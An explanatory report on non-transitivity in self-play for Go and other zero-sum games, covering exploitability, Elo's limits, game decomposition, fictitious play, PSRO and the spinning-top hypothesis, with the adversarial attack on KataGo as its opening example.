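# Does self-play become transitive as skill rises? Theory and the evidence from Go

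## Self-play, transitive games and exploitability

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against its current or recent self. Many of the strongest programs for the board game Go learned this way, including KataGo, a free program that plays well above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe an "adversary", a program they trained solely to beat KataGo. Three results form a loop: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and the adversary loses to a human amateur whom any of those professionals would easily beat.

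The loop is an exception to the common assumption that, in a game of skill, a player who beats you also beats everyone you beat. How common such loops are, and whether they get rarer as play gets stronger, affects how far one can trust a program that has only practised against itself.

### Games, strategies and results tables

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, as they do when a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do, possibly at random, in every situation that can arise. A trained program with a fixed amount of computation per move counts as one strategy, and the same program with more computation per move counts as another.

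A results table records the average payoff u(A, B) that each strategy A earns against each other strategy B. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) calls this table an "evaluation matrix". A beats B when u(A, B) is above zero. In Go, Black moves first, so a fair table averages over both colours.

A set of strategies is transitive if A beating B and B beating C always implies that A beats C. A non-transitive cycle is a set in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard case:

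| Payoff to the row | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

(Zhang and colleagues already call a game non-transitive if A merely draws with C. That is a slightly weaker condition than a full cycle, but the difference matters little in Go, where draws hardly occur.)

The best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it. For example, paper is the best response to always playing rock. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a finite transitive set without draws, one strategy beats all the others, and the equilibrium is for both players to use it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, and its equilibrium is for both players to choose each of the three moves with probability one third.

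Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it in two steps. For player i with strategy πᵢ, the shortfall is

δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

where vᵢ* is the value of the game (what player i gets when both sides play optimally), b(πᵢ) is the best response to πᵢ, and vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)) is what player i gets against it. Exploitability is the average of the two players' shortfalls, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2.

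Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and a player who always chooses rock earns −1 against the best response, paper. The shortfall is 0 − (−1) = 1 in either seat, so the exploitability is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the worst possible. Choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each lowers the exploitability to 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. Playing each move a third of the time has exploitability 0.

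Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, because finding an exact best response means searching a game with something like 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent against a fixed copy of the program and measure how well it does. The true best response does at least as well, so the opponent's result gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent wins 90% of its games and loses 10%, with colours alternating, the program's exploitability is at least 0.8. An opponent that fails to beat the program proves much less, because a better one may exist.

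Exploitability has another problem as a measure of strength, which Timbers and colleagues point out. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn the exploit. That seems more useful for games like Go, because some opponent can beat any program that falls short of perfect play, so it matters more how hard that opponent is to find.

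### How an AlphaZero-style program learns

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go from only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It has one neural network with two outputs, which are usually called the policy network and the value network as if they were separate. Given a board position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value network estimates who will win.

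Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It starts from the current position and follows possible continuations until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the search adds it to the tree, and the process repeats from the current position. The number of positions examined this way for one move is called the number of visits. With a single visit, the program effectively does no search and plays directly from its policy network.

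Which branch does the walk take? KataGo's rule, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it, is to pick the move c with the highest

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value the search has found so far after that move, P(c) is the probability the policy network gives it, and N(c) is the number of visits it has had. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the search has used all its visits, the program normally plays the most-visited move.

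The formula matters for exploits because it can keep the search from examining moves that the policy network wrongly considers unlikely. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001. After 600 visits to other moves, its bonus is 1.1 × 0.001 × √600, or about 0.03. The search will hardly visit it unless the alternatives start to look bad. Search therefore corrects the network's errors of judgement only where the network's own estimates lead it to the relevant moves.

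Training closes the circle. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move by search. For each turn it records the position, the search's distribution of visits π and the eventual result z. Later it runs the network on the stored positions, which gives a value estimate v and move probabilities p, and adjusts the network to shrink

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls v towards the actual result. The second pulls p towards the moves on which the search spent its visits. Since search plus network plays better than the network alone, the network is always imitating a somewhat stronger player, and the next round of games starts from a higher level. AlphaZero began with random weights and in Go overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program, after eight hours on thousands of specialised chips. The main KataGo run that Wu reports took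 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and 4.2 million games.

Both systems mix random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, which helps the program vary its play and try moves it would otherwise ignore. In KataGo, the noise gets a quarter of the weight. But the value network still learns only from positions reached in the program's own games, and two copies of one player tend to have the same habits. The network therefore doesn't learn the value of a shape that neither copy ever builds.

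### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes it from the board. A chain can close into a ring, which Go researchers call a cyclic group. The term is unrelated to non-transitive cycles.

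A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when moving first. Players usually make a group alive by surrounding two separate empty points, since the opponent can never fill both at once. A dead group may stay on the board for the rest of the game, but its owner can no longer save it. Judging early whether a large group is alive or dead is a big part of playing well.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them. Each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds, and White gets extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second. The computer rules that Wang and colleagues used don't include an agreement about dead stones. They count every stone still on the board, except inside territory that an algorithm can prove safe. A program that passes too soon can therefore lose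 a game that human players would score as a win for it.

In some positions, called ko, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player has to move elsewhere first. Superko rules ban any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

A weaker player may receive handicap stones, which are placed on the board before the game begins. Wang and colleagues say that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually 100% of games against any opponent, human or machine.

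### Elo ratings and the single scale

Researchers usually report the strength of these programs as an Elo rating, a system first made for chess. Each player gets one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

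Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that Elo also requires rating gaps to add up, which is a stronger assumption than transitivity. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, then A must beat C 91% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors with equal numbers of games, Elo gives all three strategies the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair, even though one strategy in each pair always beats the other.

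Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games like the following. Player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The game is transitive, and player 1 is the strongest. But player 2 wins 70% of its games on average (45% against player 1, 95% against player 3) and player 1 wins only 55%, so Elo ranks player 2 first. A player's rating depends on how often it beats weak players as well as strong ones. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when Elo's assumptions fail, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

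Wang and colleagues establish that KataGo is superhuman largely by adding up Elo gaps. Their anchor is ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assume that it stands at least 400 points above the best human, who had 3845 at the time, and then get from ELF OpenGo to KataGo using measured differences between programs and search budgets. This puts the KataGo network they attacked at about 2738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4500 when it examines 512 positions per move. They acknowledge that the sum assumes transitivity at high levels of play, so one side of the non-transitive loop that opened this report rests partly on an assumption of transitivity. That is probably harmless here, because the margin over the best human is more than 600 points and ELF OpenGo's 20 wins were against people.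 But the claim that KataGo beats professionals is still an estimate, unlike the claim that the adversary beats KataGo, which anyone can check by playing the games.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that strong self-play programs have "got past" non-transitivity may mean any of three things.

- (a) The space of strong strategies has few non-transitive cycles.
- (b) The successive checkpoints of one training run (saved copies of the network) form a ladder, each beating all earlier ones.
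- (c) The final agent is hard to exploit.

Claim (a) concerns all the strategies that someone could play in the game at a high level, including those that no program has found. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defends a version of this claim, the spinning-top hypothesis, for real-world games in general.

Claim (b) is about one path through that space, and self-play takes it for granted. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), the method assumes that a version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier ones. The training procedures do little to check this assumption. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, promoted a new network if it won 55% of its games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped the test altogether. KataGo, in its 19-day run, required a new network to win 100 of 200 games against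 the current one. Neither AlphaGo Zero's test nor KataGo's would detect a network that beats the previous one but loses to an earlier one.

Claim (c) is about one strategy and every possible opponent, however badly that opponent plays against everybody else.

A toy game shows how (b) can hold while (c) fails. Two players each secretly choose a whole number from 1 to 10 or a joker. The higher number wins, and equal choices draw. The joker beats 10 but loses to every other number.

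Suppose a learner trains on this game by self-play, starting at 1, trying small changes, and keeping any that beats its current choice. After nine improvements it reaches 10. Each of its ten checkpoints beats all the earlier ones, so an Elo curve drawn from games among them would rise at every step. Yet the final agent has exploitability 1, because an opponent who plays the joker beats it every time. That same opponent would lose to the first checkpoint. So 1 beats the joker, the joker beats 10, and 10 beats 1, which is the same kind of cycle as the one in Go.

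A more adventurous learner might also have missed the exploit. The joker loses at every stage until the last, so a learner that tried it early would have had good reason to drop it, and may have stopped trying it by the time it could win. If the learner does switch to the joker, the new checkpoint loses to nine of its ten ancestors. The ladder in this game is perfect because the run missed the exploit, which is a reason to be careful about taking a smooth training curve as a sign of robustness.

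(c) does not require (b) either. In rock-paper-scissors, a self-play run could move from rock to paper to scissors and end on the equal mixture. That final agent is unexploitable, but its expected result against each of its predecessors is only a draw.

Whether (a) holds in the joker game is less clear. The numbers alone form no cycles. With the joker included, every cycle runs through 10, the strongest number, and whether these are cycles "among strong strategies" depends on how strong one considers the joker to be. The joker loses to nine of the ten numbers, which suggests it is weak, but the game's equilibrium mixes 10, 9 and the joker in equal parts, so optimal play requires it.

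The three claims also need different evidence. Testing (a) requires a table of results among a broad sample of strong strategies. The value of that test depends on how the sample was produced, because strategies from similar training may be more alike than strong play requires. Testing (b) only requires playing the checkpoints of one run against each other. Neither table provides much evidence about (c), because the opponent that could beat the agent may be missing from both. Testing (c) requires holding the finished agent fixed and trying hard to beat it.

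## When self-play keeps improving and when it cycles

In the joker game, self-play climbed to 10 because the ten numbers can be ranked, and it ended up exploitable because the joker does not fit into that ranking. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, by David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind, shows how to split any zero-sum game where both players choose from the same set of strategies into a part that follows such a ranking and a part that does not.

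### Splitting a game into two parts

Start from a results table and give each strategy A a rating f(A), which is its average result against the whole set (including itself, where it scores 0). Then write each result as

u(A, B) = f(A) − f(B) + c(A, B)

The rating gaps f(A) − f(B) are the transitive part of the game, and the remainder c(A, B) is the cyclic part. In the cyclic part, every strategy's results average to zero, so a gain against one opponent is offset by losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every such game splits this way, even with infinitely many strategies, such as all possible weights of a neural network.

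In rock-paper-scissors all three ratings are 0, so the whole game is cyclic. The joker game has both a transitive and a cyclic part. The joker and the number 1 are both rated −8/11, and 10 is rated 8/11. Based on the ratings, 10 should beat the joker by 16/11, but it loses by 1, so the cyclic part for this pair is −1 − 16/11 = −27/11.

A large cyclic part does not prove that a game contains non-transitive cycles. Take the three players whom Elo put in the wrong order. Counting wins minus losses, their results split like this:

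| Pairing | Actual result | Rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 1 against 3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 against 3 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

The last column is a perfect game of rock-paper-scissors, yet the players have a clear order, and the ratings put them in the wrong order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player example with the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive only if the cyclic part is zero everywhere, which is a much stricter condition than having no cycles.

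The split also depends on which players are in the set. With eight copies of rock and one each of paper and scissors, paper's rating is +0.7 and scissors' is −0.7, even though each move still beats and loses to the same moves. So any measure of how cyclic a game is applies only to the players sampled.

### Why beating the latest opponent can be enough

Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as a loop that starts with some agent v₁. Each step trains a new agent vₜ₊₁ that beats the current agent vₜ, which stays fixed during training. The new agent then becomes the next opponent.

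Self-play keeps improving if the set of strategies is transitive. Agent v₃ beats v₂ and v₂ beats v₁, so v₃ beats v₁, and by the same reasoning every new agent beats all its ancestors. No agent can come back, because it would have to beat a descendant that beats it. In a finite set the loop must therefore stop, and it stops at an agent that nothing beats, as long as the training method finds a winning reply whenever one exists. That is a strong assumption. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025), a paper on self-play for racing and similar games, points out that progress can stall even in a transitive game, because the training gets stuck in a local optimum or the network cannot represent the better strategy.

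When only rating gaps matter, the best strategy is the same against every opponent, because the agent v that maximises f(v) − f(w) is the one with the highest rating f(v), whichever opponent w it faces. A sequence of opponents is still useful because win rates flatten out as the gap grows. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point improvement raises the win rate against an equal opponent by about 7 percentage points. Against an opponent 1,200 points weaker, it raises the win rate by about 0.025 of a percentage point, which a learner could hardly detect. Self-play keeps supplying opponents close to the learner's own level, so improvements produce measurable changes in the win rate.

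### The disc game

In a purely cyclic game the same loop achieves nothing, since every agent has the same average result. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game. A strategy is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and the point v = (v₁, v₂) earns

u(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against w = (w₁, w₂). This equals the two points' distances from the centre multiplied together, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. A point therefore beats everything in the half of the disc anticlockwise of it and loses to everything in the other half. Three points at equal distances from the centre and 120 degrees apart play rock-paper-scissors.

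The best response to any point other than the centre lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise. If the first agent sits at 12 o'clock on the rim, self-play with exact best responses visits 3, 6 and 9 o'clock and then returns to 12. Each agent beats the one before it by 1, the maximum. But the agent at 6 o'clock only draws with the first agent, and the agent at 9 o'clock loses to it by 1. Training in small steps also cycles. The direction of steepest improvement against the current agent is at right angles to the line from the centre to that agent, so the agent circles the centre and drifts outwards.

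The drift makes the agent more exploitable. Only the centre is unexploitable, because it draws against every opponent. At any other point, an agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre. An agent that starts at distance 0.1 has exploitability 0.1, and self-play moves it to the rim, where its exploitability is 1.

Whether cycles are visible in the results depends on which players are sampled. Bertrand and colleagues show that the disc game is transitive or cyclic depending on who takes part. If all the players lie strictly within one half of the disc, sorting them by angle gives a perfect ranking, and their results would contain no cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that a strategy that looks simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed yet.

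### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Suppose a learner starts with rock and in each round switches to the exact best response to its latest version, while its developers measure progress by adding up the rating gaps between successive versions. Elo has no finite gap when one player always wins, so the table below counts each such gap as 400 points.

| Round | Agent | Result against previous agent | Summed rating | Average result against all earlier agents | Exploitability |
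|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | 400 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | 800 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | 1,200 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | 1,600 | +0.25 | 1 |
| 6 | Scissors | +1 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Rock | +1 | 2,400 | 0 | 1 |

The round 4 agent is identical to the round 1 agent, but its rating is 1,200 points higher. The summed rating keeps growing as long as the run continues, while exploitability stays at 1. Playing each agent against all its ancestors would expose the problem in round 3, when the average score drops to 0. In a transitive game where the stronger agent always won, the average would stay at +1.

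### Fictitious play

Fictitious play avoids the problem in this example by having each player best-respond to the opponent's entire record of past moves. Brown published the method in 1951 as a way for computers to solve games.

If both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always make the same move. Paper is the best response to a record of one rock, and still the best after one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors would each earn an average of 1/3, so the tie-break gives paper again. Against one rock and three papers, scissors earns (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and paper only 0.25, so both players switch to scissors. Yuanhao Wang (2025) gives the whole run in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*: 1 rock, 3 papers, 5 scissors, 7 rocks, 9 papers and so on.

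| Rounds played | Latest move | Share of rock | Share of paper | Share of scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 16 | Rock | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 25 | Paper | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 36 | Scissors | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 900 | Scissors | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

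The average strategy approaches one third for each move. After 9k² rounds, the counts are 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k, which gives an exploitability of 2/(9k). Cutting exploitability tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. The latest move is still a single predictable choice with exploitability 1, although it changes less and less often.

Robinson proved in 1951 that in fictitious play, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The theorem covers only the averages, not the latest strategies. It also doesn't hold for all games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges.

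Convergence can also be very slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where it is proportional to 1/√t after t rounds. Yuanhao Wang refuted this, even for play without ties after the first move, with a game of ten moves per player in which the distance shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a game with rate t^(−1/k) for every whole number k from 2 upwards. For k = 8, the game has 76 moves per player, and getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about a hundred million times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove much better guarantees for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors,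 but there is no guarantee of fast convergence for games in general.

To play the average strategy with neural networks, one can store every checkpoint and draw one at random before each game, or train a second network to imitate the past ones. Karthikeyan and Pant describe the second approach, which comes from earlier work. Averaging the weights of old checkpoints does not average their behaviour. An AlphaZero-style run normally delivers its latest network rather than an average, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply.

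### Why Go has an unbeatable strategy

Optimal play in rock-paper-scissors requires choosing at random because the players move simultaneously. In Go, each player sees all previous moves before choosing the next one, and under superko the game must end because there are finitely many board positions and none may recur. These two properties guarantee an unbeatable strategy that uses no randomness.

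The argument, backward induction, works from the end of the game towards the start. For example, in a smaller game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent with one or two. With four left, the player to move takes one, leaves three, and wins.

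Go works the same way, if "position" includes the history that superko depends on. Every finished game has a winner, because the extra half point for White rules out draws. A position one move from the end is won for the player to move if at least one move wins, and lost otherwise. Repeating this for earlier positions eventually labels the empty board as won or lost, so one colour can force a win. Nobody knows which colour that is on the full board. Czarnecki and colleagues note that searching the entire tree of possible games would solve Go, but the tree is far too large.

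A player who always moves to a winning position when there is one will win every game with the favoured colour, so no opponent can do better than split the points over a pair of games with colours swapped. The strategy has zero exploitability and cannot belong to a non-transitive cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another member.

Backward induction shows that Go has an optimal strategy, but it doesn't restrict how many nearly perfect strategies exist or how they fare against each other. A strategy that plays perfectly except in one position can lose to an opponent who knows how to steer the game to that position.

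### What self-play would need to get there

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden. Suppose that, in the ideal case, each new agent is an exact best response to the previous one in every possible position, including positions the two would never reach. Self-play then works by backward induction. The second agent plays correctly whenever one move remains. The third faces an opponent that makes no mistakes on the last move, so it plays correctly whenever two moves remain, and so on. After about as many generations as the longest possible game has moves, the agent plays perfectly.

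The words "in every possible position" are essential. Suppose Black can open with move a or move b, and White has exactly one winning reply to each. An unbeatable strategy includes both replies. Now suppose each agent is an exact best response only in the positions that arise in its games against its predecessor, and forgets any reply it did not need.

| Agent | Opens as Black with | Knows the reply to a | Knows the reply to b |
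|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | yes | no |
| 2 | b | yes | no |
| 3 | b | no | yes |
| 4 | a | no | yes |

Agent 2 beats agent 1 with both colours because it opens with b, which agent 1 can't answer, and it can answer agent 1's opening, a. Agent 3 beats agent 2, agent 4 beats agent 3, and agent 1 beats agent 4, also with both colours. The run can cycle forever, even with perfect information and exact best responses, and every agent in it has exploitability 1. This kind of forgetting is plausible, since Karthikeyan and Pant describe how ordinary learning methods tend to overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones.

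Real Go training meets neither condition. It uses a limited search guided by the network itself rather than computing an exact best response. But this search favors moves that hold up against good replies rather than moves that exploit the quirks of the previous network. That makes it closer to backward induction than to the loop above, so crude cycling is probably less of a danger in Go than we would expect from the loop.

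The more serious gap is that training covers so few positions. KataGo's 4.2 million training games, at a couple of hundred moves each, contain roughly a billion positions, while about 10¹⁷⁰ can occur. A perfect player only needs the right answer in positions that its own moves allow, but the opponent's moves are unrestricted, so that still leaves vastly more positions than any run could visit. The program depends on the network generalising correctly to the rest. A network of limited size also can't store a separate answer for each position, so correcting its evaluation of one shape may change its evaluation of another.

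### How the remedies work

The standard remedies change whom the learner plays against. The simplest is to keep old checkpoints and draw opponents from them as well as from the current network. This is enough in the opening example, because a learner that faces both agent 1 and agent 2 meets both openings. Its best response must include the right reply to each, which makes it unbeatable. But if no checkpoint ever opened with some third move c, the learner gets no practice against it.

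Keeping old opponents is less effective when the pool of opponents has a fixed size. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learners that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a pool with a new strategy that beat the pool on average. No pool size stopped the cycling in the disc game, but a large enough pool usually did in games with a stronger order of skill.

Another drawback of drawing opponents evenly from an archive is that the learner plays most of its games against opponents it already beats. Prioritised sampling picks harder opponents more often, for instance by choosing each one with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the learner's win rate against it. If the learner's win rates against three opponents were 90%, 50% and 10%, it would play about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them, respectively.

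Prioritising opponents that beat the agent saves time but does not remove cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against whatever beats it goes from rock to scissors (to beat paper), then to paper, then back to rock. Balduzzi and colleagues argue for the opposite priority, training each agent against the opponents it already beats. In the disc game, training agents against the ones they lose to pulls the population towards the centre and makes it less varied, while training against the ones they beat spreads it out. Which is better depends on the aim, because a single agent is hardest to exploit at the centre, but a varied population contains better counters to weak opponents.

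Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), put these choices into one framework. PSRO keeps a growing population of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. Play the agents against each other and fill in a results table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of agents as the training opponent.
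3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture, and add it to the population.

The rule in step 2 determines the method. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that putting all the weight on the newest agent gives plain self-play, and weighting all agents equally gives essentially fictitious play. Using the Nash equilibrium of the current table gives double oracle, an older algorithm.

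In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock at first behaves just like self-play. The equilibrium of a population containing only rock is rock, and the response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is all paper, and the response is scissors. In the next round, self-play responds to scissors with rock, while double oracle finds the equilibrium of all three moves, which is the equal mixture, and nothing beats that. Zhang and colleagues work through the same example. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent, so double oracle reduces to self-play and loses nothing except the computation spent on the table.

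Evaluating the population can take considerable computation. Fifty agents make 1,225 pairings, each of which needs enough games for a reliable estimate, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main computational burden. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the population's equilibrium approaches that of the full game as long as the population keeps gaining new strategies, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which double oracle needs exponentially many rounds. The algorithm also outputs a mixture of agents, and its guarantee holds only if one plays that mixture.

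All of this depends on step 3. In the joker game, a response method that tries only neighbouring numbers will never add the joker, whatever mixture it trains against. A method that tries every option finds the joker as soon as 10 dominates the population, and double oracle eventually settles on the game's equilibrium. In Go, step 3 is a long training run with limited exploration. Czarnecki and colleagues add that such a run may return a weak strategy that happens to beat the current population, which may be what one wants if the aim is to discover exploits.

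## The argument that strong play is more transitive

AlphaZero and KataGo became superhuman with hardly any of these remedies, which needs explaining if Go contains non-transitive cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the cycles lie mostly among strategies of middling strength, so a learner that starts out reasonably strong meets few of them.

### Two intuitions about games people enjoy

The argument starts from the premise that people who practise a game want to get better and start beating less experienced players. To hold their interest, a game therefore needs a strong transitive part. Pure rock-paper-scissors has no transitive part, and hardly anybody plays it to find out who is more skilled.

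People also like games that allow many styles. An opening in chess or Go may do well against some openings but not all. Two players of similar overall strength can then have a lopsided record against each other because one's style counters the other's. Czarnecki and colleagues claim that this variety matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

If both intuitions hold, the strategies of a game form a cone, where height represents transitive strength and width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that height. The cone has a wide base full of cycles and a narrow tip of strong play. But the possible strategies also include ones that try to lose. It is easy to lose to most opponents, but few strategies lose to every opponent, including others that are trying to lose. The shape therefore also narrows at the bottom, like a spinning top.

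The spinning-top hypothesis is that real games have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues call such games "Games of Skill" and restrict the hypothesis to games that people play for enjoyment. They do not derive the second intuition, that style fades with skill, and most of the mathematics in their paper is about something else.

### How moves can carry messages

The paper's first theorem shows that a long game must contain huge non-transitive cycles, because players can use their moves to tell each other who they are. Here, a strategy is a complete plan without randomness, and results are averaged over both colours.

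A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible. With n bits, a player can send any one of 2ⁿ different messages. By Theorem 1, for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players (rounded down to a whole number), the game contains a set of strategies that produces exactly those results. The only condition is that if A beats B in the table, then B loses to A.

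The proof constructs the strategies:

1. Number the strategies and give each one a codeword, which is a sequence of moves.
2. At the start of every game, each strategy plays its codeword and reads the opponent's. By the definition of n-bit communicative, both can finish while either side can still win.
3. Each strategy now knows both numbers and looks up the result that the table prescribes.
4. Both play a prearranged continuation that leads to this result, so the strategy that is due to lose helps its opponent win. If the table prescribes a draw and the game has none, each wins one of the two games with colours swapped.

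Three Go strategies could play rock-paper-scissors this way by using their first stones to identify each other. As Black, Rock opens in the top-left corner, Paper in the top right and Scissors in the bottom left. As White, each replies at its own assigned point, chosen from three other points. After these two stones, the strategy due to lose passes for the rest of the game while the other takes over the board.

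Czarnecki and colleagues get one long cycle by choosing a table in which each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that the last loses to the first. The cycle runs through every strategy in the table.

| Game | Bits each player can send | Size of table guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5.58 | 47 |
| Go | at least 1,000 | at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| StarCraft, Dota or Quake, ten minutes | at least 36,000 | at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

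The figure for tic-tac-toe comes from a program that works through the whole game tree. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, for any 47-by-47 table, some set of 47 tic-tac-toe strategies produces it. The entry for rock-paper-scissors shows that the theorem gives only a lower bound. The game is a cycle, but the theorem guarantees nothing about it because the first move settles the game and the players can't exchange any messages.

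Go's full game tree is too large to analyse, but a restricted way of playing is enough to give a bound (Proposition 1 in the paper). The players leave the centre point empty and divide the other 360 points into two connected halves that both touch it. Each player then fills their own half in any order. These moves are always legal and never capture anything, because every chain touches either an empty point in its own half or the centre. There are 180! possible orders, so each player can send log₂(180!) ≈ 1,094 bits. When both halves are full, either side can still win, because Black can play in the centre and capture all of White's stones, or pass and let White capture Black's.

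The resulting cycle has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) members, far more than the number of positions in Go. This is possible because a strategy specifies a move for every position, so there are far more strategies than positions. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently.

### Where the long cycles are

Theorem 1 shows that Go contains enormous non-transitive cycles, but it doesn't determine how strong their members are. Every member beats one strategy and loses to another, so members are excluded only from the two extreme tips of the spinning top, where a strategy is unbeatable or loses to everybody.

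Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the thick middle because they try neither to win nor to lose, and add that humans are unlikely to play this way. That seems right for the construction above, since a player who fills half the board in a coded order will lose to any competent opponent.

But the theorem restricts only how the strategies play against each other, and the same trick can produce non-transitive cycles among strong players. Suppose three copies of a very strong Go program each use twenty early moves to encode their identity, choosing each time between two moves of about equal value. Each copy resigns if it recognises the copy it is assigned to lose to, and otherwise plays normally. Other opponents would almost never produce the code by accident, so the three programs form a non-transitive cycle while playing at close to full strength.

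Nobody would train such programs by accident, so the example only slightly weakens the hypothesis as a guide to practice. But it shows that strong strategies can form cycles, so the hypothesis has to be about how common cycles are. Whether it holds then depends largely on which strategies one counts.

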